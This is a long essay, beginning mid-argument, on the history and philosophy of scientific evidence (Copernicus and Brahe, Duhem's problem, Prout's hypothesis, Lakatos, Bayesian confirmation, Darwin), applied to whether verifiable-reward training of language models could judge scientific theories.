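Crupi argues that the evidence already favoured Copernicus in 1543, before anyone had a telescope. He lists nine familiar facts, including that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always appear to move backwards when they are opposite the Sun, and that Saturn does so more often than Jupiter, and Jupiter more often than Mars. He asks whether the core of a theory lets an astronomer derive one observation from another. If Mars sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun, then on Copernicus's theory it must lie outside the Earth's orbit, so it must appear to move backwards when the Earth passes between it and the Sun. Ptolemy's theory gives the same result only after someone has set the speed of the epicycle to match.

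Crupi argues against what he calls the epistemic luck thesis, which is popular among historians and philosophers. It holds that the early Copernicans turned out to be right but had no good evidence for their view. His nine facts do seem a good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy, but they are a weaker reason to prefer him to Brahe. Crupi treats Brahe's system as a variant of Ptolemy's, with the same core, so he gives Brahe no credit for them. But Brahe could reasonably have said that his core included the planets circling the Sun. The same derivations would then work, because the geometry is the same.

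### Was Copernicus less accurate?

Patel calls it well known that Copernicus's predictions were worse than Ptolemy's. The best surviving evidence is in Brahe's notebooks. Between 1564 and 1601 he repeatedly compared his own observations with tables based on each theory, and Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* sets out the results. For longitude, the position along the ecliptic, there are 301 comparisons:

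| | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 301 | 122 | 172 | 7 |

Copernicus did better overall, and much better for Mars and Jupiter. But for latitude, the distance above or below the ecliptic, Ptolemy was closer in 118 of 198 comparisons and Copernicus in 76. Across both sets, Copernicus was closer in 248 comparisons and Ptolemy in 240.

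The comparisons behind these totals are not independent, because Brahe often made them on consecutive nights, and he did not choose the dates at random. The totals also don't show how much closer the better prediction was. In 1600 Ptolemy was closer for Saturn in all 15 comparisons, but only by 2 to 5 arcminutes. In December 1591 Copernicus was usually closer by nearly three degrees.

The totals also don't measure the merit of heliocentrism, because the Copernican tables had newer constants than the three-century-old Alfonsine Tables, which would have helped in either system. In the lunar eclipse of September 1578, the Copernican table missed the middle of the eclipse by 8 minutes and the Alfonsine one by 58. But the Moon goes round the Earth in both theories, so this difference isn't evidence about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

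Gingerich's research is the better support for Patel's side. He compared sixteenth-century almanacs with modern calculations and found that the largest errors were about the same before and after Copernicus. Both systems could misplace Mars by around 5°, ten times the width of the full Moon. But he also noted that Brahe's comparisons usually favoured Copernicus. Both findings can be true, because a table can be more accurate on most nights and still have large errors on a few.

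In 1957 the philosopher Thomas Kuhn wrote that the tables based on Copernicus were measurably superior for most purposes. By 1962 he wrote that Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and this later view became the usual one. Judging by the notebooks, it would be fairer to call Copernicus's theory "roughly as accurate, and better for the outer planets in longitude" than "less accurate". Astronomers could see that neither system worked well. Brahe recalled that when Jupiter and Saturn met in the sky in 1563, neither theory had predicted it correctly, though Copernicus's had come closer.

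### The objection from the size of the stars

Patel leaves out the episode that best supports his point about misleading evidence. Bright stars look like small discs to the naked eye. Brahe measured these discs carefully and found that first-magnitude stars, the brightest class, were about two arcminutes wide, one fifteenth of the width of the Moon.

The physicist and historian Christopher Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, reconstructs what followed from this. In Brahe's system the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, which made a first-magnitude star about 80% as wide as the Sun. In Copernicus's system they had to be far enough away to hide the yearly shift. If the full shift was one arcminute, just too small for Brahe to detect, the stars were almost 7,000 times as far away as the Sun. A simple ratio then gives their size:

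width of star / width of Earth's orbit = apparent width of star / full yearly shift

If a star appears two arcminutes wide and shifts by one arcminute, it must be twice as wide as the Earth's orbit, or more than 400 times as wide as the Sun. If the real shift was smaller, the star had to be even bigger. Every other star would have been vastly larger than the Sun, which Brahe thought absurd. The historian Albert Van Helden, quoted in *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021), called Brahe's logic "impeccable" and his measurements "above reproach".

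The Copernicans had no good answer. Christoph Rothmann, a German astronomer who corresponded with Brahe, replied that huge stars were insignificant compared with an infinite God, and several others argued similarly. Kepler tried to deal with the problem in 1606, but *Of Mites and Men* (2018) shows that by his own figures every visible star was still far larger than the Sun.

The telescope didn't help at first. Galileo replied in 1624, correctly, that stars looked much smaller through one. But *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) explains that the telescope also made astronomers better at detecting a yearly shift by a similar factor, and they still found none. The top and bottom of the ratio above both shrank, so the stars still had to be as large as before. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus in 1651, and *The Starry Universe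 of Johannes Kepler* (2019) reports that he considered the argument from star sizes one of the few decisive ones on either side.

The mistake was to treat the discs as real, when the optics of the eye and the telescope produce them. A star's true disc is far too small for either to show. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a cluster of stars, and seen each star vanish instantly, whereas a real disc would have faded gradually. His observations appeared in print shortly after Riccioli's book. In the early eighteenth century, Edmond Halley called the apparent size of stars an "Optick Fallacy".

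For several decades, the best measurements in astronomy counted against the right theory, and more careful reasoning from them strengthened the case for Brahe's. This is much better evidence for Patel's third premise than the accuracy of Copernicus's tables is.

### When did the evidence arrive?

Patel takes 1838 as the end of the loop, but several earlier results could also count as verification.

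| Year | Result | Years after 1543 | What it counted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1610 | Galileo observes the phases of Venus | 67 | Ptolemy, but not Brahe |
| 1631 | Mercury crosses the Sun close to where Kepler's tables put it | 88 | Less accurate tables, including a Sun-centred set |
| 1687 | Newton explains the planets' orbits by gravity | 144 | A heavy Sun circling a light Earth |
| 1729 | James Bradley reports the aberration of starlight | 186 | A motionless Earth |
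| 1838 | Bessel measures the parallax of 61 Cygni | 295 | A motionless Earth |

Mercury's transit across the Sun was a demanding test because the planet had to appear on the Sun's disc on a particular day. Kepler's tables were wrong by about 13 arcminutes in longitude, less than half the width of the Sun. The tables of Longomontanus, Brahe's former assistant, were wrong by more than four degrees. The French astronomer Pierre Gassendi observed the transit but nearly missed it. According to Cambridge University Press, he first took Mercury for a sunspot because it was so much smaller than he expected.

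Gingerich (2005) writes in *Credentialing Kepler* that this success drew attention to Kepler's tables, which were difficult to use, and that Horrocks's observation of a transit of Venus in 1639 confirmed their superiority. But the transit did not show that the Sun is at the centre. The Dutch astronomer Philips Lansbergen also used a Sun-centred system, and his tables were wrong by more than one degree. Kepler's advantage was that he had the right shape for the orbits and the right speeds for the planets along them. A follower of Brahe could have put Kepler's ellipses around a moving Sun and predicted the same transit.

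Newton's theory made a motionless Earth a very unattractive option. Under his laws, two bodies attract each other and both move around their common centre of mass. The Sun is about 330,000 times as heavy as the Earth, so that centre is only about 450 kilometres from the middle of the Sun. Nobody had seen the Earth move, but claiming that it stood still meant giving up a theory that also explained the tides and falling bodies.

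The English astronomer Bradley was looking for parallax when he found a different effect, which was the first direct sign of the Earth's motion. Someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward, because the rain seems to come from ahead. Similarly, a telescope on a moving Earth has to tilt slightly in the direction of travel to catch a star's light. The angle is the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, about 30 km/s over 300,000 km/s, or roughly 20 arcseconds. The direction of the tilt changes over the year as the Earth orbits. Bradley could detect the effect a century before Bessel measured parallax because it is about 65 times larger than the parallax of 61 Cygni and doesn't depend on a star's distance. Patel claims that a strict tester would have had to wait until 1838 to reject Brahe's model, but Bradley's result made this possible in 1729.

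The choice between these dates depends partly on which rival to heliocentrism one wants to rule out. Ptolemy's system was untenable soon after 1610. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Crupi quotes, thought Brahe's system was clearly the best available until Newton's physics, which would put the turning point at 1687. Astronomers did not adopt heliocentrism especially quickly. Graney mentions an estimate of perhaps fifteen identifiable Copernicans in Brahe's lifetime.

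Patel is right about delay whichever of these dates is used. The shortest lag in the table, 67 years, is longer than most scientific careers and would be far too long for a training method that needs hundreds of rounds of feedback.

### What a verifier would have rewarded

If a developer in the late sixteenth century had built a verifier from Brahe's observations to score theories of the planets, the score for Copernicus's theory would have depended on what the verifier measured. The reader who said that any check based on the data of the time would have penalized Copernicus's theory was therefore too confident.

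If eight rollouts contained four copies of each theory and the reward was the share of comparisons won, Copernicus would have scored higher on longitude and Ptolemy higher on latitude. Copernicus would have won overall, 49.7% to 48.1%. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, even this small gap would have given the Copernican rollouts an advantage of +1 and the Ptolemaic ones −1. Leaving out Mercury would have reversed the signs, since Ptolemy wins the remaining comparisons 218 to 209. A stricter verifier that required agreement to one arcminute would have failed nearly every planetary position predicted by either theory, so the model would have learned almost nothing.

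Scores like these would mainly have rewarded newer constants. They could not have rewarded the idea that the Earth moves, because Brahe's system with the same orbits makes identical predictions. If four rollouts had used Copernicus's arrangement and four Brahe's, all eight would have received the same score, so every advantage would have been zero.

The same verifier would have been excellent at recognising Kepler's ellipses. Kepler began with a theory that the planets' spheres fit around the five regular solids, and Tao says that Brahe's data showed it to be off by about 10%. Kepler later discarded a circular model of Mars that missed Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes, an error too small for older observations to reveal. Each check took him a great deal of calculation that a computer could do in a fraction of a second. Patel suggested to Tao that a language model could try random relationships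 for twenty years, as Kepler did, if it had data like Brahe's to test them against. This part of the revolution produced the largest gain in accuracy, and it suits RLVR well.

A rule can pass a quick check by coincidence. Tao points out that Kepler found his third law, which relates a planet's distance to the length of its year, from only six data points. The German astronomer Johann Bode later promoted a numerical rule for the planets' distances based on the same few points. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres turned out to fit it, but Neptune, discovered later, did not.

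A more ambitious developer might also have checked physical plausibility, for example by penalising any theory that made the stars absurdly large compared with the Sun. This would have seemed sensible given the best data available, and it would have broken the tie between Copernicus and Brahe in Brahe's favour. The developer would have had little reason to think the check was wrong until Horrocks's observations appeared in the second half of the seventeenth century.

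## When a failed prediction does not show what is wrong

Brahe worked out how large the stars would have to be if the Earth moved and the discs he measured were the stars' real discs. The answer was absurdly large, so he concluded that the Earth stands still, but the mistake was in assuming that the discs were real.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that any failed prediction in physics leaves this sort of doubt. A physicist derives a prediction from a theory together with many things she takes for granted, including the theories that explain how her instruments work. Call the theory T, the auxiliary assumptions A and the prediction E. Then:

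1. If T and A are both true, E will happen.
2. E does not happen.
3. Therefore T is false, or A is false, or both are.

Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which both are true. If a prediction relied on a theory and nine separate assumptions, there would be 1,024 combinations, and its failure would still rule out only one.

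Duhem's best example concerns Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The physicist Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this counted against Newton's whole system, and that the error could lie in an assumption about how water acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared to. Physicists later returned to particles of light, though in a form very different from Newton's.

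Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of a whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Programmers are usually more like the watchmaker. When a program fails a test, they can run its functions one at a time, and they rarely need to doubt the computer. This is another reason code suits RLVR, besides the speed of the tests.

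RLVR can also find a faulty assumption by trying many combinations of assumptions. Suppose eight rollouts all use Newton's laws to predict a planet's path, and two of them add an unseen planet and pass. Training makes the model more likely to add the planet, but barely changes how likely it is to use Newton's laws, because all eight rollouts use them and the rollouts' advantages add up to zero. This assigns blame sensibly if some rollout contains the right assumption and the verifier rejects the wrong ones, but nineteenth-century astronomers could not count on either condition.

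### Neptune, Vulcan and Pioneer

In the first half of that century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. The prediction assumed they already knew of every planet large enough to noticeably affect Uranus's orbit. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each dropped this assumption and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within a degree of it.

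Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century, but leaves another 43 unexplained. Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, called Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the remaining 43 arcseconds without an extra planet. His theory adds about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, which comes to 43 over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

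Astronomers confirmed Neptune in a single night of observing once Le Verrier had calculated its position. Nobody could rule out Vulcan that quickly, because a planet so close to the Sun is hidden by glare except during an eclipse or when it crosses the Sun's face. An attempt to save a theory can therefore be rewarded quickly if it succeeds, but can remain unresolved for half a century if it fails.

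Patel develops this point in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. If astronomers can't find the planet that is supposed to explain Mercury's orbit, a loyal Newtonian can say that it is too small to see and build a larger telescope. If that fails, he can blame a cloud of cosmic dust, and then an unknown magnetic field that disturbs the instruments. Patel thinks it reasonable to go on looking, because any of these would have been a sensational discovery. But some of these explanations are less plausible than others. A planet too small to see would probably also be too light to shift Mercury's orbit by 43 arcseconds, unless it was improbably dense. Each failed search therefore leaves the Newtonian with fewer plausible explanations, although he can always propose another without contradicting himself.

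Nielsen added a more recent case in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. In the 1990s some physicists noticed that the two Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been. This could have been the first sign that general relativity needed replacing. Physicists now accept that the discrepancy arose because the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than the other, which pushed them very gently towards the Sun.

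He warned that historians and physicists tell stories about the rare anomalies that led to discoveries, which makes the choice look easier than it was. He estimated that 99.9% of apparent exceptions have a dull cause, as Pioneer's did. The number is surely a figure of speech, but if it is even roughly right, scientists who can't tell beforehand which kind of anomaly they have would almost always be right to assume a dull cause.

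That guess would be almost useless for making breakthroughs. A model that always blamed an auxiliary assumption would be right about 999 anomalies in 1,000 but would miss general relativity. GRPO could not easily correct the model, because all its rollouts would pass on the ordinary anomalies and fail on the important one, so every advantage would be zero.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many measured weights were close to such multiples, but chlorine's was not. An early figure was 35.83, which Prout and his supporter Thomas Thomson corrected to 36, attributing the difference to experimental error. As chemists improved their methods, the figure settled near 35.5, about as far from a whole number as possible.

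Prout's followers first blamed impurities, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurities. They then suggested that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, since 35.5 is 71 halves. This version predicted that better measurements would stay at 35.5. Patel reports that the next figure was 35.46.

More accurate measurements did not help Prout because they make this kind of test stricter. Every number is within 0.5 of a whole number, so a chemist whose measurements could be off by 0.5 could never refute him. If the error is 0.01, a randomly chosen weight has about a 2% chance of passing. Scientists normally want a better instrument to make a test stricter. A verifier that used the latest atomic weights would have penalised Prout's hypothesis more reliably with every improvement.

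The explanation came almost a century after Prout, when scientists discovered isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 75.8% of chlorine atoms have a mass of 34.97 and the other 24.2% have a mass of 36.97:

0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 = 35.45

Both isotopes have masses within about 0.1% of a whole number. The chemists had weighed chlorine correctly, but had assumed that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom. Further purification could not have exposed the mistake, because isotopes react almost identically and ordinary chemistry does not separate them.

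Patel calls Prout's theory correct and says the evidence was actively hostile to it, which is a little generous to Prout. Prout was right that atoms are built from units of nearly equal weight, but he also made a false claim about the atomic weights that chemists measure. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who concluded around the middle of the nineteenth century that Prout's law was an illusion, was right about the measured weights. The evidence counted against Prout's deeper idea only because nobody could yet separate that idea from the false claim.

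### Michelson, Lorentz and Einstein

Physicists in the 1880s believed that light was a wave in the ether, a substance that filled all space. If the Earth moved through the ether, an observer on Earth should notice an ether wind. Albert Michelson looked for this wind by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two arms of equal length at right angles, and bringing them back together.

Let L be the length of each arm, v the Earth's speed through the ether and c the speed of light. The two round trips should take these times:

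along the wind: (2L / c) × 1 / (1 − v²/c²)

across the wind: (2L / c) × 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 km/s, so v²/c² is about one part in 100 million, and the trip along the wind should take longer than the trip across it by half that proportion. Interference between the returning beams can reveal a difference that small. Michelson found no difference in 1881, nor did he and Edward Morley in a better version of the experiment in 1887.

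Nielsen points out that Michelson was comparing several theories of the ether, and the result ruled out only some of them. Popular accounts often present this experiment as disproving the ether, but the ether could still exist if, for example, the Earth dragged it along, because there would then be no wind at ground level. Michelson believed in the ether until he died. In the 1920s, the physicist Dayton Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California and thought he had detected a wind at that height.

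Lorentz kept a stationary ether and instead gave up the assumption that an object's length does not depend on its motion. If the arm pointing along the wind shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), the first time above equals the second and the experiment detects no difference. Lorentz also worked out the equations for converting measurements made at rest in the ether into those made while moving through it. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 uses the same equations but has no ether, and lengths and times differ between observers who move relative to each other. Einstein later said he wasn't sure whether he had known of Michelson's paper at the time. Nielsen thinks he probably had, but that the paper did not decide his thinking.

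When Nielsen corrected Patel's claim that no experiment could separate Lorentz's view from Einstein's, he was referring to measurements of muons from about 1940, perhaps published in 1941. Muons are short-lived particles that form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere. A muon at rest survives for 2.2 microseconds on average. One travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light takes about 33.5 microseconds to descend 10 kilometres, more than 15 average lifetimes, so without relativity only about one in four million should survive the descent. According to relativity, time passes ten times more slowly for a muon at this speed, so roughly one in five should survive. Nielsen said the measured rates matched relativity.

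Lorentz had introduced a quantity called local time, which, as Nielsen understands it, was a mathematical convenience. The muons' lifetimes appear to follow local time as if it were simply time. Nielsen thought Lorentz would probably have patched his theory again if he had still been alive.

Patel may have weakened his claim more than he needed to. If Lorentz's theory also says that motion through the ether slows every physical process by the same factor, it predicts the same number of muons as Einstein's. The muons therefore count against a version in which local time is only a convenience, but they can't rule out the version with this added assumption. But Lorentz would have had to assume separately that whatever makes a muon decay also obeys his equations. Einstein derived the slowing from two general principles, so it applies automatically to particles that nobody had yet discovered.

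### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. He thought scientists should try hard to refute their theories and should not add assumptions merely to save a refuted one. This view explains why science should prefer risky predictions, but it is awkward to follow when a prediction fails. If astronomers had dropped Newton's laws as soon as Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they would not have found Neptune. A defender of Popper can reply that the new planet was a fair addition because a telescope could test it. That is true, but astronomers could also use a telescope to test for Vulcan, the planet wrongly proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

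Lakatos wanted a standard closer than Popper's to what good scientists do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted", so a failed prediction can't be enough to condemn one. He therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws in the Newtonian programme, and gives scientists hints about which auxiliary assumptions to change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for instance, a Newtonian should look for another body that might be pulling it.

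A progressive programme must predict new facts, and researchers must then find some of them. The Newtonian programme met this standard with Neptune, and again when Halley's comet returned at the predicted time and place. Its prediction of Vulcan was also new, but it failed. The half-unit version of Prout's hypothesis also made a failed prediction, that chlorine's atomic weight would stay at 35.5.

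Under Lakatos's original rule, general relativity got no credit for explaining the 43 arcseconds in Mercury's precession, because astronomers had known about them for decades. He later accepted a change proposed by the philosopher Elie Zahar. Under the revised rule, a known fact counts as a new prediction if the programme's hard core was not designed to explain it. General relativity meets this condition because Einstein built it to solve other problems. The change is sensible, but it makes the test harder to automate. Two rollouts might end with the same equation, one by deriving the 43 arcseconds and the other by adjusting a constant until they came out right. A verifier that compares only the final answer with the data would score both rollouts equally.

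Critics also object that Lakatos's test works only in hindsight. He allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, but he did not say how long scientists should wait. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who dedicated a book to him as a "fellow-anarchist", charged that Lakatos talked about rationality but had no real rules to offer.

One of Lakatos's own verdicts went badly wrong. In 1974 the philosopher Peter Urbach, working closely with him, judged that the research programme explaining differences in average IQ scores between groups by their environments was degenerating compared with genetic explanations. Thirteen years later the psychologist James Flynn published evidence of large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which genes could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but that this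 one was embarrassing.

The objection shows that the test is a poor way to forecast how a programme will do, but we can still use it to assess how the programme has done so far. By 1900 the search for Vulcan had a bad record, and an astronomer could see this without knowing what would replace Newton's theory of gravity. Evidence about a programme accumulates the whole time, so Patel goes too far when he writes that we can judge one only after decades or perhaps centuries. It is still hard to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

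### How a Bayesian divides the blame

Bayesian philosophers answer this with probabilities. They treat a scientist's confidence in a theory as a number between 0 and 1, and they use Bayes's theorem to revise it when new evidence arrives:

P(T given the result) = P(result given T) × P(T) / P(result)

P(T), the prior, is the scientist's confidence in T before the result. P(result given T), the likelihood, is how strongly she would have expected the result if T were true. By logic alone, she can deduce only that T or A is false. If she starts with different degrees of confidence in T and A, she can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to lower her confidence in each.

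Jon Dorling proposed this solution to Duhem's problem in 1979, and the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied it to Prout ten years later. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter critical of the Bayesian approach, gives their priors and results. Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis (T) a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption that the measurements are accurate enough to test it (A) a prior probability of 0.6. They treated the two as independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

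The calculation also needs a likelihood for the chlorine result in each case. If T and A are both true, the result is impossible. Suppose that it has a probability of 0.02 if only T is true, and of 0.01 if T is false:

| Prout's hypothesis | Measurements | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Not accurate | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
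| False | Accurate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| False | Not accurate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.0082 |

The new probability of T is 0.0072 / 0.0082, or about 0.878, and that of A is 0.0006 / 0.0082, or about 0.073. These match the published results. The failed prediction barely changes confidence in the theory but greatly reduces confidence in the measurements. Howson and Urbach concluded that it was rational for Prout and Thomson to keep the hypothesis and correct the data.

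This is a direct reply to Patel's claim that early judgement is almost impossible. A chemist in 1816 could estimate how much a bad result should worry her, and revise that estimate as results came in, even though she could not know whether the theory would turn out to be right. With these numbers, each further anomaly with an independent source of error would multiply the odds on T by 0.8, so ten of them would lower the odds from 9:1 to slightly worse than even. The method can therefore also justify giving up on a theory, and a chemist who used it could have changed her mind without waiting for the discovery of isotopes.

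Dorling's own example is the Moon, which appeared to be slowly speeding up. The French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's laws explained this, and astronomers celebrated the result as a triumph. Adams later found an error in the calculation, so the same observations now disagreed with the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that tides have a negligible effect on the Earth's rotation. They were right, since tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation and so affects how the Moon appears to move.

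Using the same priors, Dorling found that the failed prediction should have lowered confidence in Newton's theory only from 0.9 to about 0.897, while lowering confidence in the assumption about tides from 0.6 to 0.003. When the prediction had seemed to succeed, it should have raised confidence in Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.996. On this account, astronomers who celebrated the first result and were little troubled by the second were not being dogmatic, because the success should have changed their confidence in the theory far more than the failure did.

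Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explained that most of this difference comes from the rival theories. Almost every serious alternative to Newton's theory had just as much trouble with the Moon. Let r be the share of the rivals' total probability that belongs to theories that would have led astronomers to expect the result. Then:

new odds on T = old odds on T / (1 + r × odds on A)

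Dorling estimated r at 1/50. The odds were 9 on T and 1.5 on A, so the new odds on T are 9 / 1.03, or about 8.74, a probability of 0.897.

The formula gives the same answer for Uranus and Mercury. When each anomaly first appeared, Newton's theory was well established, the assumption that there was no unseen planet was only plausible, and no rival theory predicted what astronomers saw. A good Bayesian would have concluded both times that an unseen planet was the likely cause, and would have been wrong about Mercury. This partly supports Patel. The formula gives sensible odds for anomalies in general, but it can't identify the exception when both cases have the same inputs.

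Suppose that decades of failed searches raise confidence that Vulcan doesn't exist to 0.95. If r is still 1/50, confidence in Newton falls only from 0.9 to 0.87. If a rival appears that predicts the anomaly and takes over all of the rivals' probability, r becomes 1 and confidence in Newton falls to 0.31. It would fall further if the rival predicted the exact figure, as general relativity did. So the anomaly becomes strong evidence against the old theory only after somebody has thought of a better one, and the formula can help scientists evaluate that new theory but not come up with it.

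A failed prediction can even support the theory that made it. Dorling describes an experiment by Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas, who tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents inside matter. The predicted effect was there, but the theory's figure for its size was wrong by a factor of two. Physicists still took this as strong support for the theory, because without the currents they would have expected no effect. An automatic check that required the right number would have given the theory a reward of zero.

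### Where the priors come from

Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that this only restates Duhem's problem. Someone who swaps the probabilities of T and A will use the same theorem to blame the theory instead, so we still have to decide which probabilities are right. A Bayesian who knows how an episode ended can usually find probabilities that fit it, which Mayo calls a homework problem.

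How much the choice matters depends on the case. The table below keeps the likelihoods from the Prout calculation and changes only the priors. The first two rows are Howson and Urbach's own:

| T before | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A chemist who already doubted Prout's hypothesis, as in the third row, would have gone on doubting it and kept most of her trust in the measurements. *The Duhem Problem* points out that many chemists in continental Europe were always sceptical, and argues that a prior of 0.9 ignores them. The last row shows what should have happened as methods improved. Once chemists had 95% confidence in the measurements, a single conflicting result should have lowered even a firm believer's confidence in the hypothesis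 to below one half.

Dorling's example holds up better when the priors change. If he swaps his two priors, so that Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption about tides at 0.9, Newton's theory still falls only to 0.56, while the assumption drops to 0.067. To reverse his conclusion, a critic would have to change the likelihoods as well. But his figure of 1/50 is a judgement, based on his estimate of how a typical scientist of the time would have spread her confidence over the alternatives, including those that nobody had yet thought of.

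The Prout calculation has two further weaknesses. First, it treats T and A as independent, but chemists believed in whole numbers because of measurements made with similar equipment and techniques. *The Duhem Problem* argues that evidence good enough to support Prout should also have been good enough to count against him. Second, the calculation lowers confidence in the measurements to 0.073, even though they were fairly accurate. The real error was the unspoken assumption that pure chlorine contains one kind of atom. Howson and Urbach could define A broadly enough to include that assumption, but no chemist in 1816 would have known to do so.

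Mayo prefers to test the assumptions directly. In her view, a scientist should blame the theory only if the auxiliary assumption has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false, and should blame the assumption only if there is equally good evidence against it. Otherwise the scientist should say that they don't know yet. Astronomers did this when they looked for Neptune, and engineers could settle a case like Pioneer this way by working out where a spacecraft's heat goes. Testing assumptions directly also replaces one slow question with several that can be answered faster, some of which might suit RLVR. It wouldn't have helped Prout, since chemists could hardly test an assumption they did not know they were making.

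Duhem thought that physicists settle these disputes by what he called good sense, not by logic alone. Good sense is vague, and it does not bring everyone to the same conclusion at the same time. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years, correcting it again and again, while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of waves. Biot gave up after Foucault measured the speed of light in water. By Duhem's argument, Biot could have kept defending particles without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense.

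## Whether scientific judgement can be turned into a reward

Nobody can fully state the judgement in Patel's fifth premise, which is close to Duhem's "good sense". If a developer could express even part of that judgement as a score, RLVR could use the score as a reward. One of Patel's examples is a theory for which no decisive test was available.

### Darwin, Lyell and Wallace

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 172 years after Newton's *Principia*. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel finds it odd that natural selection came later, because it seems much simpler. Individuals vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and individuals better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring. The biologist Thomas Huxley called himself extremely stupid for not having thought of it, and Patel doubts that anyone felt that way about the *Principia*.

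His explanation is that people could test Newton's theory better than Darwin's. Newton could check his law against the Moon's orbit in one calculation. Darwin's evidence came from fossils, the distribution of species across continents and islands, and pigeon breeding. It was circumstantial and mostly about the past, and no single piece was overwhelming.

Weak evidence can add up. In the Bayesian terms used for Prout's hypothesis, a fact that is twice as probable if the theory is true as if it is false doubles the odds on the theory. Ten independent facts of this kind multiply the odds by 1,024. A computer can do the multiplication instantly, but someone has to judge, as Darwin did, how much a given fossil should change the odds and whether it merely repeats the evidence from another fossil.

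In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Nielsen said that animal breeders must have known large parts of the idea for a long time. He credits Darwin with seeing how central it was to biology and working hard to connect it to geology and everything else he could. On this view, much of Darwin's achievement was collecting and connecting evidence, which seems easier to train than a flash of insight.

Most biologists accepted common descent fairly quickly, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause of evolution until the 1930s, when researchers combined it with genetics. Darwin had no good account of inheritance. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, also calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was too young for a process as slow as natural selection, wrongly assuming that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. A developer who checked theories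 against the best physics of the 1860s would therefore have penalised Darwin's, much as Brahe's estimates of star sizes counted against a moving Earth.

The age of the Earth had mattered earlier too. In *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830, Charles Lyell argued that slow processes had shaped the Earth over an immense time. If the Earth were only about 6,000 years old, as Archbishop Ussher had calculated from the Bible, species would have to change so fast that people would notice within their lifetimes. Nielsen thinks evolution looks unworkable without at least tens of millions of years.

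Alfred Russel Wallace independently reached nearly the same theory and sent Darwin his manuscript, and their colleagues presented both men's work together in 1858. Both men credited Lyell. Patel concludes that deep time and the other new evidence were probably prerequisites, since nobody had the idea for so long and then two people had it at almost the same time. He had first wondered why a similar idea in the Roman poet Lucretius led nowhere for nineteen centuries. He found that Lucretius imagined a single burst of creation followed by a single weeding-out, with no continuing process and no common ancestor.

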